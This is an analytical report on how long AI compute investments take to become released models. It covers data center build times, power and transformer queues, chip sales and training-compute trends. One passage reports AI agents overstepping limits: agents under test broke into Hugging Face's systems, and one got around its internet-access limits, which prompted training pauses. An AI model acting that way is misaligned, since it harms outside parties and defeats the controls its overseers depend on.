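Texas has since made such schedules less certain. Kern reports that Governor Greg Abbott effectively froze new grid connections for data centers in August 2026 and told the state's environmental agency in September to stop issuing data center permits. The agency returned to normal reviews on 16 November, but Abbott's successor, Hinojosa, has promised her own pause after she takes office in January. Abilene's large substation already looked complete when the freeze began.

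The New Mexico site has more immediate problems. On 24 September, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that Oracle had sent the notice over energy delays. A force majeure clause protects a company from penalties when events outside its control prevent it from keeping a contract. Oracle later said that such notices do not by themselves mean a project is delayed, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD*. But the site's gas pipeline had been pushed back to February 2027, and the project was still waiting for an air permit. A week before the notice, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected completion in the last quarter of 2028, with about 5.1 million H100-equivalents.

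ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети*, relaying The Register and the research firm Aterio, reported in October that grid delays could push back the launch of Oracle's Wisconsin site, planned for the second half of 2027. The company that would build the power lines cannot start without approval from the state's utility regulator. The regulator accepted its application as complete but then withdrew that decision, and the review began again in September. Aterio considers partial power in December 2027 and full power in October 2028 realistic, but says these could slip to June 2028 and April 2029 if the regulator is slow. It expects Oracle to need months of tests after the first connection, so the main computing load would start growing only in the first quarter of 2028.

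## How long the lags are and what sets them

Among the six frontier models with the best-documented histories, the total lag ranges from 10 months to well over two years.

| Model | Commitment | Chips running | End of pretraining | Release | Total lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About March 2021 | By about March 2022 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 24 |
| Gemini Ultra | Unknown | Partly since 2020 | After 10 May 2023 | February 2024 | Unknown |
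| Llama 3 405B | March to December 2022 | Late 2023 | April or May 2024 | July 2024 | 19 to 28 |
| Grok 3 | August 2023 to April 2024 | September 2024 | About January 2025 | February 2025 | 10 to 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | By May 2024 | September 2025 | Possibly March 2026 | April 2026 | At least 23, if pretrained in Abilene |
| GPT-6 Astra | By May 2024 | December 2025 | Possibly July 2026 | September 2026 | At least 27 |

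The pretraining dates for the two newest models are the least reliable. The GPT-5.5 date comes from a participant in the forum discussion *GPT5.5 released*, who relied on a report of 24 March 2026 that a model codenamed Spud had only recently finished pretraining. Brockman confirmed that Spud was GPT-5.5. That would leave little more than a month for everything after pretraining. The date for Astra is an outside tracker's estimate, from *GPT 6*.

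### Why some lags are short

A company can order chips, put up a building and arrange power at the same time, so the slowest of the three decides when a full-size run can start:

*L* = max(chips, building, power) + pretraining + post-training and tests

*L* is the total lag, and the terms in brackets are lead times. For Grok 3, the wait for chips was between four and 13 months, and the building and its generators took about four. Pretraining took another four months and the later work six weeks, which gives the 10 to 18 months in the table. Spending more to shorten a lead time in brackets saves no time unless it is the longest one. If xAI had finished the building in two months but still waited a year for its chips, Grok 3 would have come out no sooner.

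Companies with short delays usually already had the part that takes longest to get, or found someone who did. xAI took over an empty factory, and Google trained Gemini on TPUs it owned. Crusoe had a substation in Abilene but no buildings, and the first took 16 months.

### Larger investments take longer

In a 2025 article on lead times, Epoch AI estimates the delay for each size of investment from what a laboratory would have to wait for. These estimates include the time up to the model's deployment, so they are closer to total lags.

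| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
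| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Cloud customers can rent hundreds or a few thousand chips, enough for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, sometimes by reserving them only hours ahead. Chip factories take much longer: those in the US took about two and a half years to build between 2010 and 2020, and permits and planning can add years more.

Epoch AI concludes that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. Its table supports this, with the lead time growing by four to five years over the four tenfold steps from $30 million to $300 billion. But near the end of the article, Epoch AI calls it plausible that a tenfold increase adds "4 months instead of 8 months", without explaining how the eight months relate to the year. If each tenfold increase adds 12, eight or four months, a hundredfold increase would add 24, 16 or eight months respectively.

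xAI's two sites allow a rough check with the same builder. Colossus 1 needed just over four months from the first work to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 needed 15 and a half months to reach 1.1 million. Eleven times the compute took eleven months longer, which is closer to a year per tenfold increase than to four months. But this is only one pair of sites, and because the newer chips are faster, Colossus 2 had only about 4.4 times as many of them.

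The article also predicts that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute. It argues that investors will pay for one tenfold increase at a time, waiting to see the returns on the resulting product before paying for the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. At 2025 growth rates, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

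The weak point is the assumption that investors wait. Epoch AI itself notes that investors might learn enough from better benchmarks before a product is out, and that developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Stargate's builders started on two more Texas sites in the third quarter of 2025, before OpenAI had released any model trained in Abilene. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has also doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the record sites of 2026 result from decisions made in 2024 and early 2025, so a slowdown caused by more recent delays would not be visible yet.

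### How long a gigawatt site takes

A common rule of thumb is that an AI investment takes 18 to 36 months to produce a model. An early version appears in *Steel, Servers and Power*, a 2024 essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia argued that developers had until then been able to fit a larger cluster into an existing data center and train a model in six to 12 months. The next clusters would need new buildings, adding 18 to 24 months of construction before training, for a total of 24 to 36 months. Sequoia expected the spending of mid-2024 to produce results between late 2025 and early 2026. Abilene, where land clearing began in May 2024, fits that forecast fairly well.

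Newer data give a shorter time for construction alone. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years, and the institute's November 2025 newsletter reported that gigawatt sites can take two years or less (Epoch AI, 2025). However, sites start operating many months before they reach a gigawatt.

At Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, land clearing began on 9 February 2024, and the first seven buildings were operating by 23 June 2025, a little over 16 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Those buildings held Amazon-designed Trainium2 chips equivalent to 300,000 H100s. Amazon cools the site mostly with outside air, so it did not need the large chillers that builders had to install in Abilene. Nine more buildings were running by March 2026.

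Other accounts of the same seven buildings give very different times. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction to September 2024 and reports seven buildings running within seven months. Counting from the land clearing to October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed that about 500,000 chips were running, gives 20 months. DataCenterNews's figure leaves out the seven months between the first clearing and September 2024.

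Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted when five sites would reach one gigawatt of total facility power. This includes cooling and is 20 to 50% higher than the power for the computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. Applying that margin to Epoch AI's later estimates gives the dates on which three of the sites passed one gigawatt.

| Site | Land clearing | First operation | Gigawatt predicted | Gigawatt reached | Months from clearing to gigawatt |
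|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 | 29 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 15 to 16 |

The average is just under two years, but only Colossus 2 took less than that. The other two sites in the forecast were later still. Epoch AI had expected Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, near Atlanta, to reach about a gigawatt in March 2026 and Meta's Prometheus to do so in May. At the end of November, the computers drew 636 megawatts at Fayetteville and 676 at Prometheus. Fayetteville was therefore still below a gigawatt, and Prometheus had reached one only if overhead added as much as 50%.

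All five predictions were too early, some by as much as the length of the forecast period. Forecasts made further in advance were less accurate. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* relayed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt about nine months after work began. Some sites do run ahead of forecasts. Epoch AI had not expected Colossus 2's next expansion until February 2027, but by the end of November it had raised its estimate for the site to 1,246 megawatts.

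These build times are partly assumptions. Epoch AI counts from the first visible clearing or construction, and unless it has better evidence, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and a working building. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, it moves the opening date later. If a site opened three months after its roof was finished and Epoch had no evidence of the opening, the estimated build time would be too long.

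Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, used Epoch AI's data in *The Compute Coalition* to compare US projects by power source. Projects with on-site power took 13 months on average from the start to the first operating phase, and projects that waited for the grid took 25. The models trained on Colossus and in Abilene came out five to 11 months after the first large cluster was ready. Adding those months gives 18 to 24 months for on-site power and 30 to 36 for the grid, so the rule of thumb holds up, and the power supply accounts for most of its range.

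The two averages include projects still under construction, counted by their planned opening dates, which tend to slip. The Carnegie researchers also suspected that the sites in Epoch AI's data were unusually fast, and raised their own estimates to 18 months for on-site power and 30 for the grid. That would put a model's release 23 to 41 months after the start. Neither set of figures includes the earlier search for land and customers.

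### Waits for equipment in 2026

| Item | Current wait | Earlier wait |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers, North America | More than 2 years on average, up to 5 | 1 year before the pandemic |
| Large gas turbines, from about 50 megawatts | 2 to 3 years or more | Not given |
| On-site power of all kinds, US | 1 to 2 years | Not given |
| Connecting a new power plant to the US grid | 5 years on average in 2023 | Under 2 years in 2000 to 2007 |

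The Carnegie range for transformer waits comes from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who combined published data with industry interviews. A data center on the grid needs very large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. Manufacturers build them to order, skilled workers are scarce, and tariffs have made parts harder to plan for. According to TechTarget's *Beautiful insanity*, the founder of a fiber-optics company told an industry conference that the wait was longer, at five to eight years, but the Carnegie range is safer to use.

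The grid figure applies to power plants, not data centers. It affects data centers indirectly, because a utility that can't add generation may refuse a large new customer or make it wait. Texas connects new projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the US, because it lets generators start before line upgrades are finished and cuts their output when the lines are full. Anthropic also blames years of delay on a patchwork of regulations, though it buys data centers and would gain from faster permits.

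Data centers used to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power with gas turbines, but these are now scarce too. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines, like those xAI rented, are still available sooner, but supply is tightening.

Chips usually arrive after most of the construction is done, and the buyer can order them while the building goes up. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an order of tens of thousands of chips takes six months to arrive, which adds no delay to a project whose building takes 16 months. The wait does cause delay when a company already has space and power, as Meta did in 2023. It would also cause delay if the large buyers together wanted more chips than the factories could make, and a major factory upgrade takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for machines.

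### When rivals order at the same time

A queue gets longer when orders arrive faster than the manufacturer can fill them. Economists and engineers call this congestion. For a steady producer, the wait for a new order is about

wait = orders not yet filled ÷ yearly output

Suppose a factory makes 100 large transformers a year and has 100 on order, so a new customer waits one year. Then several AI companies decide to expand, and orders rise to 200 a year. Twelve months later the backlog is 200, so a company that took a year to react waits two years for its transformer, while one that ordered at the start of the rush waited one.

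The factory still makes 100 transformers a year. Competition between the companies changes who gets them first and how much they pay, but output rises only when the factory expands, which takes time. A race can therefore delay its own effect on AI progress, because companies that join late wait longer than those that started it. In the hypothetical project that took 20 months from signature to release, an extra year in the queue would move the model's release from two years after ChatGPT's launch to three.

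Companies also have a reason to order more than they need. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt US data center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less. Ordering a spare turbine or applying to several utilities at once costs little by comparison, but it lengthens the queue for everyone else. A sales manager at the network company Cisco told the conference that the largest cloud companies were buying more than they needed and that waits for equipment were the longest since the pandemic. He also advised customers to get their orders in.

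People in the industry told the Carnegie researchers that two thirds of data center requests for power disappear when developers have to pay for their place in the queue. If so, a fee could shorten the wait quickly without new equipment. Without a fee, utilities may plan for demand that never comes, and real projects wait behind requests that will be dropped.

AI companies added to existing queues, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of the delay the AI race has caused. US grid queues had grown long by 2023, before the large sites of 2024 and 2025, and the Carnegie paper attributes this largely to the number of small renewable energy projects. Transformers were already scarce after the pandemic.

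Congestion can also end quickly when suppliers can expand. By UBS's estimates, the wait for an H100 fell by at least half between late 2023 and February 2024. By 2026, the bigger constraint was power equipment, whose manufacturers expand more slowly. Builders have responded by avoiding the grid, including at several Stargate sites.

### From a working cluster to a released model

Once the chips run, the remaining months depend on the length of the training run and on what the developer does afterwards.

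If training runs keep getting longer by 40% a year, a run that lasts three months in 2026 would last almost six in 2028, adding about three months to the total lag. Epoch AI, which derived the trend from 38 models, estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

Longer runs eventually stop paying off, because a developer that starts later can use better algorithms and cheaper hardware. A simple model shows where the limit lies. If the run has to end on a fixed date, a run of *T* years must start *T* years earlier, with older tools, and the useful compute is

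*E*(*T*) = *T* × *g*^(−*T*)

where *g* is the factor by which algorithms and hardware together improve in a year. *E* is largest when *T* = 1 / ln *g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold improvement in hardware for the same money, so *g* is 4.05 and *T* is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is also the institute's own central figure, within a range of six to 14 months. It expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from 2025 to 2029. After that, growth in training compute would have to come from more or faster chips, and the developer would again depend on construction.

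Astra may already be close to that length. *GPT 6* estimates that its training began in about January 2026, which would make the pretraining run roughly six months long, compared with the 90 to 120 days that Infobae gave. Neither duration comes from OpenAI. In six months, the same 100,000 chips at the same utilization would perform 1.2 to 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The time between the end of pretraining and release has not grown. It was seven months for GPT-4, two to three for Llama 3 405B, about six weeks for Grok 3, and perhaps two months for Astra. Post-training may still have grown a good deal without delaying release, since developers can start it on smaller models or unfinished versions before pretraining ends. It also uses the same chips as pretraining. PC Gamer's article *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reported that a large part of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment,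 meaning training and testing the model so that it behaves as its developer intends.

A model can also be released in stages. Axios reported that paying ChatGPT users got GPT-5.5 as soon as it came out on 23 April 2026, while software developers had to wait until OpenAI had added more protection against misuse in cyberattacks. Astra went first to a limited set of organizations. A chart needs a single release date for each model, and for models like these that date can vary by days or weeks depending on which stage is used.

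In 2026 safety problems began to interrupt training as well. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, from 14 to 28 August according to *GPT 6*. Astra came out six days after the pause ended, so the pause could have delayed that project, which took more than two years, by about two weeks at most. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

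OpenAI set no end date for its next pause. After an agent got around the limits on its internet access on 20 September, the company said it would stop other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Charts of release dates omit shelved models like this one, even though OpenAI has already used the compute to train it.

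## When faster growth in training compute should appear, and whether it has

Some spending commitments produce working chips within weeks and others take three years, so a jump in AI spending shows up in training compute data in stages. We can date those stages from lead times and spending records before looking at that data.

### Capacity as a sum of past commitments

Economists studied delays of this kind long before AI companies ran into them. Prescott and Kydland (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, built a model of the business cycle in which new productive equipment takes more than one period to construct. For computing capacity, the same idea gives

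*N*(*t*) = *w*₀*C*(*t*) + *w*₁*C*(*t* − 1) + *w*₂*C*(*t* − 2) + …

*C*(*t*) is the capacity that companies commit to in quarter *t*, and *N*(*t*) is the capacity that starts working in that quarter. Each *w* is the share of commitments with a given lead time, so *w*₂ is the share that takes two quarters. The shares add up to one. Total capacity is the sum of *N* over all past quarters, minus the capacity of chips that companies have retired.

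Suppose companies commit to 100 units of compute every quarter, then double that to 200. They can rent 10% of each quarter's commitment immediately, while 40% arrives after three quarters and 50% after six. The capacity added each quarter rises from 100 units to 110 immediately, to 150 after three quarters and to 200 after six.

If commitments grow at a steady rate, such as fivefold every year, new capacity grows at the same rate, because every term in the sum does. The lag makes capacity arrive later but doesn't change its growth rate. The length of the lag therefore can't be inferred from years of steady growth, only from a change in the growth rate.

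Spending records also lag investment decisions. Prescott and Kydland modeled a project's cost as spread evenly over four quarters. Christiano and Todd (1996), in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations*, objected that real projects begin with a long planning phase that costs little. They cite a survey of industrial projects that took 22 months on average, including seven months of planning at the start. In a second survey, of 25 projects, companies had spent less than 5% of the total cost after three months. Both surveys date from the 1960s, but spending on an AI data center probably comes even later, since chips make up much of the cost and arrive near the end.

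The compute of a company's largest run depends on two more things besides capacity:

*F* = *s* × *K* × *T*

The compute used in a training run is *F* = *K* × *s* × *T*, where *K* is the company's working capacity in FLOP per second, *s* is the share of it that goes to the run, and *T* is the length of the run. If *s* falls, capacity can surge while *F* keeps growing at its old rate. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or customers, according to media reports that Epoch AI collected.

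### When the cloud companies began to spend more

Capital expenditure (capex) is what a company spends on buildings and equipment. Listed companies report it every quarter, so it is the most regular public record of commitments, though it also includes warehouses and offices.

The largest cloud companies' combined spending was no higher in the first year after ChatGPT than in the year before. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent $127 billion in 2023, the same as in 2022, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024). Vaux, in *With 2H23 right around the corner, will the rebound happen?*, reported that cloud spending fell everywhere except at Microsoft in the first quarter of 2023. In the third quarter, data center spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was only about 1% higher than a year earlier, according to an estimate in Data Center Frontier's *Dell'Oro Previews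 Q3 Data Center Capex Assessment for Major Cloud Providers* (2023).

Although these totals were flat, companies were shifting money to AI. Fierce Network's *Hyperscalers are spending big on AI* cited an analysis showing that total capex at seven large cloud companies fell in the second quarter while their AI spending accelerated. S&P Global (2023) reported that Amazon expected to spend slightly more than $50 billion in 2023, down from $59 billion, because it was building fewer warehouses, but was increasing its investment in AI.

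The totals changed direction at the end of the year. The table combines figures from Platformonomics (2023), CIO Dive and GeekWire, with the change from a year earlier in brackets.

| Quarter | Microsoft | Alphabet | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | $11.2 billion (+70%) | $8.1 billion (+11%) | Amazon $12.8 billion (−19%) |
| Q4 2023 | $9.7 billion (+54%) | $11.0 billion (+45%) | |
| Q1 2024 | $14.0 billion (+79%) | $12.0 billion (+90%) | Meta $6.7 billion (slightly down) |

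Microsoft's fourth-quarter figure covers property and equipment and may leave out leases, which would explain why it is lower than the third-quarter figure. Microsoft increased its spending first, and Alphabet followed in the fourth quarter of 2023. As late as October 2023, Platformonomics had found "no sign of a ramp in GPUs" at Google. Meta spent less in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier but raised its plan for the year to between $35 billion and $40 billion. In 2024, the four companies spent $251 billion, up 62% from $155 billion in 2023, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025).

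Epoch AI, which also includes Oracle, estimates that capex grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. It chose that starting point to coincide with GPT-4's release, so the date isn't evidence of when spending began to grow faster.

Because payments follow decisions, companies probably made most of the decisions behind the rise between mid-2023 and mid-2024. In the delayed-response model, *d* is the time from ChatGPT's launch to a new commitment, so *d* was around seven to 19 months for most of the industry and shorter for Microsoft.

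### The surge in chip sales

Chip sales reacted sooner than total spending. New computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 analysis by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Quarter | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 226,000 | 71,000 |
| Q4 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 |
| Q1 2023 | 152,000 | 92,000 |
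| Q2 2023 | 274,000 | 212,000 |
| Q3 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 |
| Q4 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 |

Quarterly sales of chip capacity more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's launch. Customers must have ordered some of these chips before the launch, as Meta may have done for Reels.

The nearly sixfold rise over the year is the product of two changes. Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips in the last quarter of 2023 as a year earlier, and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful because buyers had switched from the A100 to the H100. Nvidia had announced the H100 in March 2022, so most of that switch would have happened without ChatGPT. The race can more plausibly explain the larger number of chips, but sales had dipped in late 2022, and the number only doubled between the second quarter of that year and the last quarter of 2023.

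A one-year surge raises capacity but doesn't keep growth high afterwards. The 2.5-fold rate since 2024 is well below the fivefold growth of training compute, so developers could stay on the old trend only by using a larger share of the world's chips or training for longer. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further. Epoch AI does not find this slowdown statistically significant and thinks it could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

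### Four arrival windows

Combining the commitment dates with the lead times gives the periods in which models with a race effect should have come out.

| Source of extra compute | Commitments | Time to release | Release window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips, moved to training | December 2022 to mid-2023 | 12 to 13 months | December 2023 to July 2024 |
| New chips in existing buildings | January to June 2023 | 16 to 25 months | May 2024 to July 2025 |
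| New buildings with on-site power | July 2023 to June 2024 | 18 to 24 months | January 2025 to June 2026 |
| New buildings that wait for the grid | July 2023 to June 2024 | 30 to 36 months | January 2026 to June 2027 |

The first row is based on Google and Meta. Google released Gemini a year after ChatGPT's launch, and Meta released Llama 3 405B about 13 months after deciding to transform its fleet. The second row adds together the eight to 11 months that customers waited for an H100 in late 2023, about three months for installation, and the five to 11 months from a working cluster to a release. The installation time comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, as cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The building rows use averages from the Carnegie researchers' comparison of US projects.

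These windows are rough, and real projects can fit more than one. Grok 3 fits two of the rows because xAI put new chips into an old factory with on-site power. Orders placed after June 2023 would also extend the second window, though waits for chips shortened in early 2024. The sequence of the windows matters more than the exact months. Moving chips can produce only a one-time gain, so a lasting change in growth should start no earlier than mid-2024, and a change that depends on large new sites should start between 2025 and 2027.

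### How soon a faster trend would stand out

Suppose again that the race raised the growth of training compute from fivefold to sevenfold a year.

| Years after the break | Growth at the old rate | Growth at the new rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5× | 7× | 1.4× |
| 2 | 25× | 49× | 2× |
| 3 | 125× | 343× | 2.7× |

Sevenfold growth would be a large change for the companies that pay for it, but the gap is small compared with the error in estimates of training compute. Epoch AI labels its estimates by quality and expects "confident" ones to be within a factor of three of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of ten, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. For a single model, the gap would take 3.3 years to exceed the error in a confident estimate and almost seven years to exceed the error in a likely one.

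Averaging several models gives a better estimate, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If ten models each had an independent error of up to a factor of three, the error of their average would be about a factor of 1.4, small enough to detect the gap after a year or so. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because Epoch AI often has to assume the same utilization for many runs. If it assumes 40% and all the developers reach 50%, averaging doesn't remove that error.

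Growth rates averaged over a long period also understate a recent change. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Seven lies outside that interval, but this does not rule out a recent rise to the sevenfold rate, because five years of fivefold growth followed by two of sevenfold growth average only 5.5. If growth had risen to sevenfold at the start of 2025, the average since 2020 would not pass six until about the end of 2030.

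Among the top ten models by training compute, Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth to larger numbers of chips, and the rest to faster chips and longer runs. On a logarithmic scale, 40% of fivefold annual growth is a 1.9-fold annual increase in the number of chips. If chip speed and run length kept growing at the same rates, developers would have to increase the chips in their largest runs 2.7-fold a year to reach sevenfold growth.

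### Release dates against training dates

The choice of date can change a measured growth rate by as much as the race effect does in that example. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual estimate for Grok 3 is about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is plausible for its hardware, since 100,000 H100s running for four months at 30 to 50% utilization would perform between 3 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By these estimates, Grok 3 used about 23 times as much compute as GPT-4.

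| Dates used | Interval | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Release, March 2023 to February 2025 | 23 months | 23^(12/23) ≈ 5.1× |
| End of pretraining, August 2022 to January 2025 | 29 months | 23^(12/29) ≈ 3.7× |

Frontier training compute kept exactly to its old fivefold trend when models are dated by release, but fell well short of it when they are dated by the end of pretraining. The six-month difference comes from the stage between pretraining and release, which took OpenAI seven months and xAI about six weeks.

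A chart of release dates can therefore show fast growth just because companies have become quicker at finishing and testing models. Competition may well have caused this speedup, but that would be an effect of the race on when models are released. The speedup also can't continue for long, since xAI already takes six weeks for this work, which leaves little time to cut.

The calculation depends on the two compute estimates and on Musk's date for the end of Grok 3's pretraining. If GPT-4 took twice as much compute as estimated, the rates would fall to roughly 3.5 and 2.7. These uncertainties would not narrow the gap between the two dating methods much, and two models are too few to establish a trend with either method.

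### The largest known runs

In 2024 Epoch AI tested whether the growth of training compute had changed. It fitted several curves to its data up to May 2024: steady exponential growth, growth whose rate changes on one date, growth with a sudden jump, and growth that keeps accelerating. It scored each curve on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

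For notable models as a whole, no other curve consistently fit the data better than a constant growth rate. Among the ten largest language models at any given time, Epoch AI found a slowdown around mid-2020, when language models caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. After that, the training compute of the top ten language models grew 5.0-fold a year, with an interval from 3.1 to 7.3 that includes both the old rate and the hypothetical new one. Epoch AI wrote that it could not rule out an acceleration. It also found no decisive evidence that Gemini Ultra marked a speed-up at Google.

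The test could hardly have detected a lasting effect of ChatGPT, because the data ended as the window for new chips opened and the method rejected any break with fewer than ten models on either side. When Epoch AI fitted a jump to all notable language models, the best-fitting date was November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's launch, but that date is almost certainly noise. The estimated growth after the jump was 71-fold a year, with an interval from about four-fold to almost 10,000-fold, and steady growth scored better.

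The table compares the largest runs with a line that passes through GPT-4 and grows fivefold a year.

| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Fivefold line (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | Announced December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8.4 × 10²⁶ |
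| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.6 to 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |

Up to early 2025, the models lie close to the line. Grok 4 is somewhat below it, but within the error of the estimate. Astra is three to nine times below the line, and would still be below it even if post-training had doubled its compute.

The Astra figure is the least reliable because it relies on outside guesses about the length of the run. Other companies may have trained larger models in 2026 without saying so. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave the fivefold rate in November 2026, but the institute acknowledged in May that it had limited data on closed models beyond early 2025. The fivefold rate therefore mostly describes the years before the windows for new buildings opened, so it is weak evidence that growth stayed the same in 2026.

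### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number version of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern and probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern.

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster". Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered the resulting model worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

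Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to the techniques behind reasoning models, which made extra post-training much more productive. In its round-number example, a developer that might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to reach the same performance with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments, data and time, at a time when Anthropic was beating it at programming.

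If this account is right, competition reduced training compute in 2025, because a company in a hurry chose a smaller model that it could improve quickly over a larger one that would have taken many more months. Analysts who expect the race to produce larger training runs would instead see smaller ones.

The explanation also implies when larger training runs should return. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that the cheap gains from post-training would run out within about a year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since described Astra as its largest training run, so the forecast appears to have been right. But it was a modest forecast, because runs can get larger again without returning to the fivefold trend.

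Growth in OpenAI's total capacity never slowed in the same way. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the company had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 GB200s, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or about 15% of its capacity at the end of 2025. It therefore used most of the chips it gained after ChatGPT for something other than this run, and they would not appear in a chart of the largest runs.

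### Whether the delay can excuse any result

A sceptic can fairly complain that the lag argument makes the race effect untestable, because people who believe in the effect can explain away any chart. When no break in the trend appeared in 2023, they could say that it was too early. When none appeared in 2024, they could point to the shortage of chips, and in 2025 to the time needed to build data centers. They can also change the date that a chart uses, count a different set of models, or say that the new chips went into experiments.

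This complaint is valid against anyone who chooses the lag after seeing the data, because the delayed-response model has enough adjustable parameters to fit almost anything: the shares *w*, the time to commitment *d*, and the share of capacity *s* that a company gives to its largest run. While a window is still open, the sceptic's explanation also needs fewer assumptions.

Researchers can estimate the lag from other records, such as satellite images of construction, waiting times for chips and quarterly accounts, and then accept the dates that follow. On that basis, three of the four windows have closed. Gemini Ultra, the best candidate for an effect of moving chips, lies on the old trend line. If growth had risen to sevenfold when the window for new chips opened in May 2024, the largest run would have reached about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, the largest known run at the time,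 used about 40% of that. With an error factor of three, this comparison is not conclusive, but it is some evidence against a speed-up, as is Astra. The window for new buildings with on-site power closed in June 2026, but outsiders have too few compute estimates for that year's models to tell whether those buildings changed the trend.

The delay therefore no longer explains why moved chips and early chip orders produced no visible break. Either the race added little to the growth of the largest runs in that period, or something else cancelled its effect, most plausibly the turn to post-training. The second explanation is easier to believe because Epoch AI has evidence for it independent of the missing break, but it is still an addition to the original argument.

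### Predictions that can fail

The windows above are partly reconstructions, because the data up to 2026 already existed when the dates were worked out. Predictions about later years are a fairer test of the argument.

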